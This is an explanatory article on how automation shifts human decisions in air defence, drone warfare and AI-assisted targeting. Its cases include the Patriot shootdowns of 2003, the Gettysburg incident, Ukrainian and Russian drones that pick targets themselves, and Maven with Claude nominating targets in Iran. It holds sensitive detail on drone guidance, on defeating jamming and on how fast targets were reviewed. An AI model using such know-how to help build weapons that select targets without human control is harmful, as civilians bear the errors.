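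During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to work through the steps. The number of Scuds they stopped is disputed. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home very confident in the system. In its 1997 manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the U.S. Army told crews to fight ballistic missiles in automatic mode because the time for an operator's decisions was "very limited". It also warned that the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft rises greatly in defensive operations. Meanwhile, the Army had reduced its crews' experience level and training.

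Hawley had argued against this course in a 1992 paper that the Army didn't act on. A senior technical specialist on the Army's later inquiry read the paper and told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery also could not compare its picture with those of other units, because some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had a minute or less to decide and believed a missile was heading towards them. They accepted the classification and the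 battery fired, killing both airmen. According to Hawley, the rules permitted the shot as self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further engagement, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This change led directly to the next death, although it looks like a sensible way to restore human control over firing.

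On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own radar seeker, locked onto a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be there, and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew what they had hit.

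An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. It is also hard to say who decided to shoot down the F/A-18, since the director made a decision about launchers and somebody earlier had chosen the mode, but nobody made a decision about the aircraft itself.

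### One bad label in twenty thousand flights

In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. The task force credited the system with success against all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in Iraq. It also found that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The third problem was that the Army operated the system largely automatically and had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would have suited a heavy missile attack. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

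Its figures show why the automatic setting suited this war so badly. In thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were nine missile engagements, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The two friendly aircraft shot down were roughly one in 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the eleven engagements Hawley counts, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the software had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. A system accurate enough for a large missile attack can therefore be unacceptable when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

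After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can ask for permission. Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

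### Twenty years later, with people firing

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg is an Aegis ship and fired on its captain's decision. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives a timeline from the Navy's investigation.

The identification equipment on the American ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and so had Link 16, the data network that tells each unit where the others are. On 21 December, American aircraft took off around 5 p.m. Greenwich time to strike Houthi forces in Yemen. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. This surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg, who called his superiors with concerns.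 Later that night, the cruiser's team believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, but two were still in the air and appeared on its screens as "unknown".

At 11:25 and 11:26 the cruiser fired one missile at each of two jets, having mistaken at least one of the jets for an anti-ship cruise missile. The first jet's crew had been watching the ship and assumed it was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target and exploded in the water. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

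Unlike the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data, the Gettysburg's captain put too much faith in bad data. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that the network and identification equipment were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they still found his decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. The Navy had removed him from command in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command, in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody pushed back hard enough.

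The facts are less settled for the three US F-15E fighters lost over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six aircrew survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which most people would take to mean missiles fired from the ground. A day later, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited people familiar with the incident who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal then quoted an unnamed US official as saying that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026),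 a second official said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. The defence publisher Janes called the one-pilot account uncorroborated.

If the account is right, no automatic mode was involved. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot in this position should query the other aircraft's transponder and, without a friendly reply, go and look at it. The former pilot found the episode "perplexing", and inferred from the survival of all six aircrew that the missiles came from behind and were probably heat-seeking. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

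No final investigation result appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which covers losses up to September 2026, still relies on CENTCOM's March report for the three jets. On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz. In a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16. Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles in the area shortly before.

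### Deciding on the mode instead of the target

These cases don't show whether people or automatic modes are safer, because they are all failures and nobody publishes a matching list of correct decisions. The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg's mistake, which gives some idea of how many decisions go unreported.

The cases show that time pressure produces errors with and without automation, and that the errors begin in similar ways. Friendly or civilian aircraft share the sky with real attackers, an identification system fails or gives a misleading answer, and the crew has just come under attack or expects to. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, includes another example, the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down over Tehran in January 2020. Iran had fired missiles at American bases hours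 earlier and was waiting for retaliation. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

Automation changes which human decision matters most. Rogers decided about one aircraft, using the evidence he had about it, but an officer who switches a battery to automatic decides in advance about every contact that will meet the software's criteria until someone switches it back. The officer can't weigh evidence about aircraft that haven't appeared yet. He or she can only forecast what will be in the sky over the next few hours and check whether the criteria would match any of it by mistake. The Army's procedure in 2003 fitted an incorrect forecast of heavy missile attack.

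Hawley thinks the automatic mode is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. Operators who distrust the machine and insist on checking each target during such an attack could lose the base they are defending. US policy allows for this by exempting some supervised defences of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

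### Getting back from automatic to manual

The physical part of taking back control is quick. A Patriot operator can switch to semi-automatic mode or press a button that shuts off the radar, which destroys any of the battery's missiles still in flight. Shutting off the radar also wipes every target from the battery's screens, so a crew under real attack would hesitate to do it. An Aegis crew can deactivate a doctrine statement or turn the key that blocks launches.

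Knowing when to intervene is much harder. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They notice problems later than someone doing the work by hand and take longer to understand them. Over months, they also lose the skill to run an engagement themselves. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew is officially supervising it.

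People can be slow to stop shooting even when they have been firing by hand. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, an officer in the chain of command, gave no order to hold or cease fire.

Hawley thinks supervising such a system takes more training than operating an older one by hand, because the operator has to understand how the software reaches its conclusions to notice a bad one. Before 2003, Patriot training consisted largely of rote drills that got crews certified for duty. Hawley wants trainees to work through difficult, ambiguous cases at the console so they learn from experience when the system is reliable and when to check its conclusions. Simulators help, but crews can't easily rehearse extreme situations that nobody has thought of.

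The Army followed some of this advice. It accepted that the system can be wrong, added oversight to engagement decisions, and began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003, which included teaching them how to query the software about a classification. As of 2017, it had not made the courses much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when the test departed from its script.

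Practice at a single console would probably not have been enough for the crew of the Gettysburg, who needed to know what the carrier's aircraft were doing. The two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. A strike group official told investigators he would have liked a joint exercise longer than two days. The group had worked through a list of events without time to repeat the ones that went badly.

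## What happens when jamming cuts the link to the operator?

A Patriot crew may have only seconds to decide, but it can normally count on its order reaching the launcher. Drone pilots in Ukraine often have enough time to decide but an unreliable radio link. A pilot may watch a parked truck for several minutes, be quite sure what it is, and then lose control of the drone in the last few hundred metres because a jammer has blocked its signal.

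Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry explosives and crash into their targets. A pilot steers them using live video from an onboard camera. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes how these drones are lost. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and use larger machines to jam much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupt Ukraine's own drones. Hills and buildings block the signal too, often just as the drone descends towards its target.

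A drone flying at an assumed 25 metres a second takes ten seconds to cross the last 250 metres to its target. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time, so a drone that loses its link to the pilot at the edge of the jammed area and flies straight on will miss the truck.

### A strike from launch to impact

One FPV strike typically takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). A pilot flies each drone, an engineer prepares the explosive, another operator watches the sensor and jamming data, and a commander decides whether to attack. The same paper reports that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Automating any step therefore saves a great deal of labour, which matters to Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers.

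Before launch, the crew can look for targets on Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, microphones and civilians, and shows almost every unit commander enemy positions on a phone or tablet. It also carries live drone video, helps units tell friend from foe and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. One network of listening posts can put an approaching drone on Delta's map within about 12 seconds.

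Many Ukrainian crews use a targeting system called VGI-9, and CSIS describes a flight with it in some detail:

1. The crew enters a PIN that unlocks the targeting function, so that a captured drone is less useful to the enemy.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area by hand while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
3. If the signal starts to fail, the pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction. With luck the drone comes out on the other side of the jammed area and the pilot regains control.
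4. The pilot searches for the target, confirms it by eye on an enlarged part of the picture, and locks on.
5. The drone steers itself into the target. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds.

The last step is terminal guidance, in which the drone follows and hits a target a person has already chosen. In a version made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around a moving truck. One algorithm then follows the truck through the video while another flies the drone. The module costs about $50 to $100.

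### Where the last human decision falls

| Control | What people choose | What the drone does by itself | Last chance to stop the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The target and the whole flight path | Stays stable in the air | Until impact, if the link holds |
| Terminal guidance | One particular object on the screen | Follows that object and hits it | At lock-on, if the link then fails |
| Onboard target selection | An area or route, and kinds of target | Searches, picks an object and hits it | At launch, or when the link ends |

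With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, but has to choose it earlier if the drone locks on from farther away. According to CSIS, better recognition software has increased the lock-on distance from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. For a drone flying at 25 metres a second, this increases the time between the pilot's last decision and impact from 12 seconds to 40, and then to 80. A longer lock-on distance helps the drone get past jammers with a longer range, but it also leaves more time for the scene to change. A person walking along the road can cover about 55 metres in 40 seconds. Delta might show the crew that a Ukrainian patrol has just reached the target, but the crew could not send the drone a new command.

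Armies have long accepted this kind of gap. The American Javelin anti-tank missile, in service since the 1990s, also follows a target that a soldier locks onto before firing.

Tracking can also go wrong. Every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made of foam and plywood, has basic terminal guidance. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) explains that the drone's software follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying it. If smoke briefly hid a tank, such a tracker could presumably lock onto a bus instead.

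Target recognition software labels the objects a drone detects. A Ukrainian system called ZIR recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, as well as civilian cars and minivans, and locks on from about a kilometre away. It is a decision aid as long as a pilot makes the final choice, but it can become part of an autonomous weapon if the drone attacks whatever it has labelled. A label such as "minivan" doesn't show who is inside.

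### How much terminal guidance improves the odds

Interviewees from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies gave CSIS similar figures: 10 to 20 per cent of strikes succeed without autonomous navigation, and 70 to 80 per cent succeed with it. Crews using it need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

The study summarises this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who reach 30 to 50 per cent by hand, so guidance would improve their results 1.4 to 2.7 times. That fits another finding, that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in a day or less. The improvement comes partly from defeating jammers and partly from making up for inexperienced pilots, who also have to cope with a picture that arrives two or three seconds late.

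These figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that make such systems, and nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison. Success means a hit within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. A large improvement is still easy to believe, because the drone no longer needs the radio link during the few seconds when the link is most likely to fail.

In 2024 Ukraine bought about 10,000 drones with AI guidance, roughly 0.5 per cent of the total. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that Bondar thought the armed forces wanted at least half of that year's purchases to have AI guidance. Valle (2026) reports in the Norwegian article *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones forward in Ukraine") that in June 2026 Ukrainian crews were still flying their drones by hand until close to the target. Russian crews launched about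 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025.

### What the recovered V2U drones show

The V2U is a small Russian attack drone with a 1.2-metre wingspan and a warhead of about 3 kilograms. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its computer is built around a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia. The drone navigates without satellite positioning by comparing the view from its camera with stored photographs of the terrain.

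United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported that a pilot could take manual control of the early drones through a Ukrainian SIM card. Drones that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for this link. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other means of communication, according to CSIS. Nobody could have steered these later drones, approved their targets or called them back.

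However, a missing modem does not prove that a drone picks its own target. *Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026, in Ukrainian) points out that the American Tomahawk cruise missile was matching camera images to stored pictures in the 1980s. People still chose where each missile would strike. The evidence that the V2U selects its own targets is its behaviour in the air and its software, which reportedly includes a trained object-detection network called YOLOv5.

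In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route near a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the group made decisions autonomously. But the drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by marks painted on their wings, but says this is an inference.

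It is also unclear how well the V2U chooses targets. Calibre Defence, a British defence publication, thinks recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers is very achievable but expects "a lot of nuance" in the broader claim. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is sceptical, but it was published before anyone had recovered a V2U without a modem.

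*Defining Autonomy* seems to contradict itself. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true if they use different standards. CSIS's standard for end-to-end autonomy requires a machine to receive a goal, then plan its own route, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The V2U appears to fall short of this, because crews load the terrain pictures beforehand and the May 2025 group started with a planned route before leaving it. But the US definition of an autonomous weapon covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a V2U without a modem probably meets it.

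It is well established that Russia has flown V2U drones with no link to a human and with hardware that can recognise targets. The drones likely select targets in combat, and CSIS also uses the word "likely" in its study of Russia. There is no reliable public figure for how often they do this or how often they choose the wrong target.

### The drone at the petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone, apparently a Molniya, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. Three days earlier, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov had warned that Russian forces were now using an autonomous Molniya there in large numbers (Kostenko, 2026, *Russia is using autonomous Molniya drones with AI on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia*, in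 Ukrainian).

Dubow (2026), in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, writes that the drone had no connection to its operator and "determined targets on its own". The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, attributes more of the responsibility to people. It reports that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and that the drone selected a target itself only on the last stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It never reached a tank because it failed to steer around a nearby building.

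If this is right, the Russian operators delegated a narrow choice of target within a place they had selected, and the deaths resulted from a navigation failure on the way there. The operators had still sent an explosive to a civilian petrol station with instructions that made its gas tanks the likely target. A pilot with a working link might have seen the people there and turned away, or might have continued the attack.

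Investigators know this much because the drone's makers failed to encrypt its recognition software, which was found on a Jetson Orin module in the wreckage, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. Ukrainian companies encrypt such software to stop Russia from copying it. If Russian developers start doing the same, it will be much harder to find out what a crew told a drone to look for.

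Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. It is safer to call them the first documented deaths of this kind, because V2U drones without modems had been flying since the previous autumn and may have killed people earlier.

### Keeping the pilot connected

An army can respond to jamming by restoring the link to the operator instead of making its drones autonomous. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable behind it as it flies, and the video and steering commands travel through the cable, where a radio jammer cannot reach them. By September 2026, these made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard is only one branch of Ukraine's forces, but it faced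 severe jamming and chose to keep human pilots on a large scale.

The cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and stays in the air for less time, and the cable's length limits how far the drone can fly. CSIS contrasts this with the Molniya, whose terminal guidance gives it comparable protection against jamming without reducing its range or payload. The Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres.

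Armed forces can also make radio links more robust. A relay drone hovering high up can pass signals over a hill to another drone, although crews can't always get one into position. Some radios switch frequencies when a jammer blocks one. In 2024 a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, worked despite seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its position for a rocket strike. Software helped it navigate without satellite positioning, but people still decided whether to fire. Such equipment makes more sense on a reusable aircraft than on a single-use drone like the Molniya, which at first cost about $300.

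Some very long drone flights still need a pilot. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which attacks Russian oil refineries, has to cross a 60-kilometre belt of jamming at the border. An operator told CSIS about a target more than 1,250 kilometres away and a 15-to-20-page mission plan that described the flight minute by minute. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how they maintain the link.

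A refinery does not move, so people can choose the exact point of impact days in advance. Terminal guidance is enough to hit a moving truck if the pilot can see it before the signal fails. Jamming pushes an army towards letting drones select their own targets mainly when the target moves or hides and the link fails before anyone has found it. Crews could still decline to attack under those conditions, though they would lose some targets. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that they won't decline, and that battlefield incentives will override human judgements about proportionate force and civilians.

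### Interceptors face jamming and speed together

Interceptor drones are small aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. Ukraine needs cheap defences like these because Russia attacks with so many drones. In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, or some 170 a day, along with 222 missiles.

A pilot can often catch the slower, propeller-driven attackers from behind. If the interceptor flies at 80 metres a second and the attacker at 50 (both assumed speeds), the gap closes by 30 metres a second. With a video delay of two seconds, the attacker appears 60 metres farther away than it is, which is awkward but leaves the pilot time to correct.

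The same interceptor cannot chase down a jet-powered attacker flying at 140 metres a second, so it has to approach from the front or the side. Head-on, the two close at 220 metres a second, and with a two-second delay the pilot sees the target 440 metres farther away than it is. Even a skilled pilot cannot steer the last part of that approach by eye. Jamming could also break the link at that moment, including jamming by Ukrainian units trying to stop the same attack. Terminal guidance deals with both problems because the interceptor tracks the target with its own camera and steers itself, without the link or its delay.

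Ukraine's defences as a whole were shooting down 55 per cent of jet drones by September 2026, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026), but the figure does not show how much interceptors contributed. Ukraine has placed more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv, which fire clouds of shrapnel at jet drones on their final approach (NV, *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds*, 2026). A ground turret can be linked to its operator by cable, which jamming cannot cut, so speed is the main reason to automate it.

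People can still assign the target before an interceptor locks on, and choosing one is usually easier in the air than on the ground. Ukraine closed its airspace to airliners in February 2022, and very little that flies like a jet drone towards a city at night is civilian. Automatic fire would therefore have fewer chances to hit the wrong aircraft than it did with Patriot in 2003. But Ukrainian jets and drones share that sky, so the defenders need an accurate picture of where they are, which Delta is partly meant to provide.

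The Fourth Law wants to go further and station sentry drones in front of a trench that would watch the sky and launch by themselves when an enemy FPV drone appeared. Russian engineers had begun training the V2U to dodge Ukrainian interceptors by June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). If an interceptor pilot sees the V2U turn after a two-second delay, he or she will steer towards a place it has already left.

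## What happens when software proposes targets faster than staff can check them?

A pilot chasing a V2U has to hurry because the target is moving. A headquarters or missile factory doesn't move, but finding one, identifying it and matching it with a weapon has traditionally taken armed forces a lot of labour. Software now does much of this work, so a small staff can propose hundreds of targets a day. Somebody still has to check that each one is a headquarters or a factory.

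The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 campaign against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir became the main contractor. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, puts the number above 100,000 by September 2026.

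### From a yellow box to a strike order

Maven first brings data together on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Analysts used to collect this data from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, says analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

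Image-recognition models search satellite pictures and drone video, and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels because the models make mistakes. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The models have probably improved since then.

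*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that Maven can list candidate targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. For each target, it proposes aircraft or missiles and compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
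|---|---|---|
| Combine data | Puts many sources on one map | Keep the underlying databases up to date |
| Detect | Marks and labels possible targets | Confirm or correct the labels |
| Nominate | Lists and ranks candidates | Verify that each is a lawful target and put it forward |
| Match a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles | Choose one and judge the risk to civilians |
| Approve | Presents the proposed strike | Decide whether to attack |
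| Assess | Gathers damage reports and drafts a new list | Judge whether the strike worked |

Accounts differ on how much of the ​target nomination is automatic. When the war began, Maven included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In practice, the difference may be small if an officer has only a minute or two to turn a point of interest into a target.

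At the Council on Foreign Relations event *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that software may help find a target but a person decides whether to hit it. That person is usually a three-star commander, though the most sensitive targets may go up to the defence secretary or the White House. For a target that has just appeared, the whole process can take less than ten minutes. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said at the same event that it takes four clicks, and he compared the program to repackaged business software.

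### How 20 people came to match 2,000

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps tested Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

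This comparison was between exercises in 2023 and 2024 and a war two decades earlier, not between two teams working through the same targets with and without the software. The ratio of 20 to 2,000 compares only the number of staff needed, not how often each cell misidentified a target.

Most of the saving probably came from work that involves little judgement. If Cukor's percentages applied to the 2003 cell, only 3 per cent of its effort, or the work of about 60 people, went into analysis. If software did all the gathering, 60 people could match the cell's output. The corps used 20, so either each of them did the analysis of three people or the software did some of the analysis too. Cukor's figures are a rough recollection, but they show how an army could cut staff by a factor of 100 without reducing the attention each target gets by nearly as much.

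The corps hoped to go much faster and ultimately help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That leaves 3.6 seconds for each decision, or 72 seconds if 20 people divide them up. Not every tactical decision concerns a strike, but at that rate people would have very little time to think about the ones that do.

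CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement. This is possible if staff use the time they save to check targets more carefully. If commanders use that time to attack more targets, the checks get no better and may get worse. Shanahan once hoped automation would give analysts more time for review, but he is no longer sure it will, because the pressure to "do more" has become so intense.

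### How long could anyone look at each target in Iran?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, put the total at more than 5,500 on 11 March, and a White House count that Klare cites put it at more than 13,000 after 38 days. By these figures, the pace fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to roughly 400 a day until Cooper's announcement, and then to about 290 a day.

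In the same announcement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, Cooper said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI tools could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, made a similar claim to Congress in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) credits Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but a page later he says the time needed to coordinate targets fell "from weeks to hours". The seconds presumably refer to searching and sorting data, since nobody can read a target file that quickly.

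Feldstein estimated that reviewers had about seventy seconds for each target on the first day. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds each, assuming one officer checks them all in turn for the full 24 hours. But several officers can check targets at the same time, and they can start before the war begins. The table shows how much these assumptions change the estimate. In the last four rows, staff work 12 hours a day and only check targets.

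| Who checks, and when | Targets | Time for each target |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, non-stop on the first day | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| One officer, non-stop for 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes |
| 20 staff, on the first day | 1,000 | 14 minutes |
| 20 staff, in the two days before the war | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| 20 staff, in the two weeks before the war | 1,000 | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 2,000 staff, on the first day | 1,000 | 24 hours |

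These times are totals for the whole staff. If an analyst, a lawyer, a weapons specialist and someone who estimates civilian harm all have to look at the same file, each gets about three and a half of the 14 minutes.

Public information doesn't show whether each of the 1,000 targets received closer to 86 seconds of attention or a full day's work. There are no public figures for how many people checked targets, how many targets came from lists prepared before the war, or how often reviewers rejected one. Even senior members of the House committee that oversees the armed forces lacked a clear understanding of how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Shanahan and Feldstein both want the Pentagon to measure how well the targeting worked, and Shanahan would compare the performance of people, machines, and the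 two together.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles struck the compound while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

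Reports of the death toll differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilians, including 120 children. Just Security gives at least 165, and Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gives 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. Human Rights Watch's statement on the early findings, *Iran*, says its researchers matched some names on lists of the dead with labels on body bags and caskets, which confirms some deaths but not a total.

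The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. A fence went up to separate the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers disappeared and that the building gained three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the military develop targets, still labelled the building a military site in the data it passed to CENTCOM, where officers used that data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

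At least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

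The New York Times reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that officers had used outdated data. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the information.

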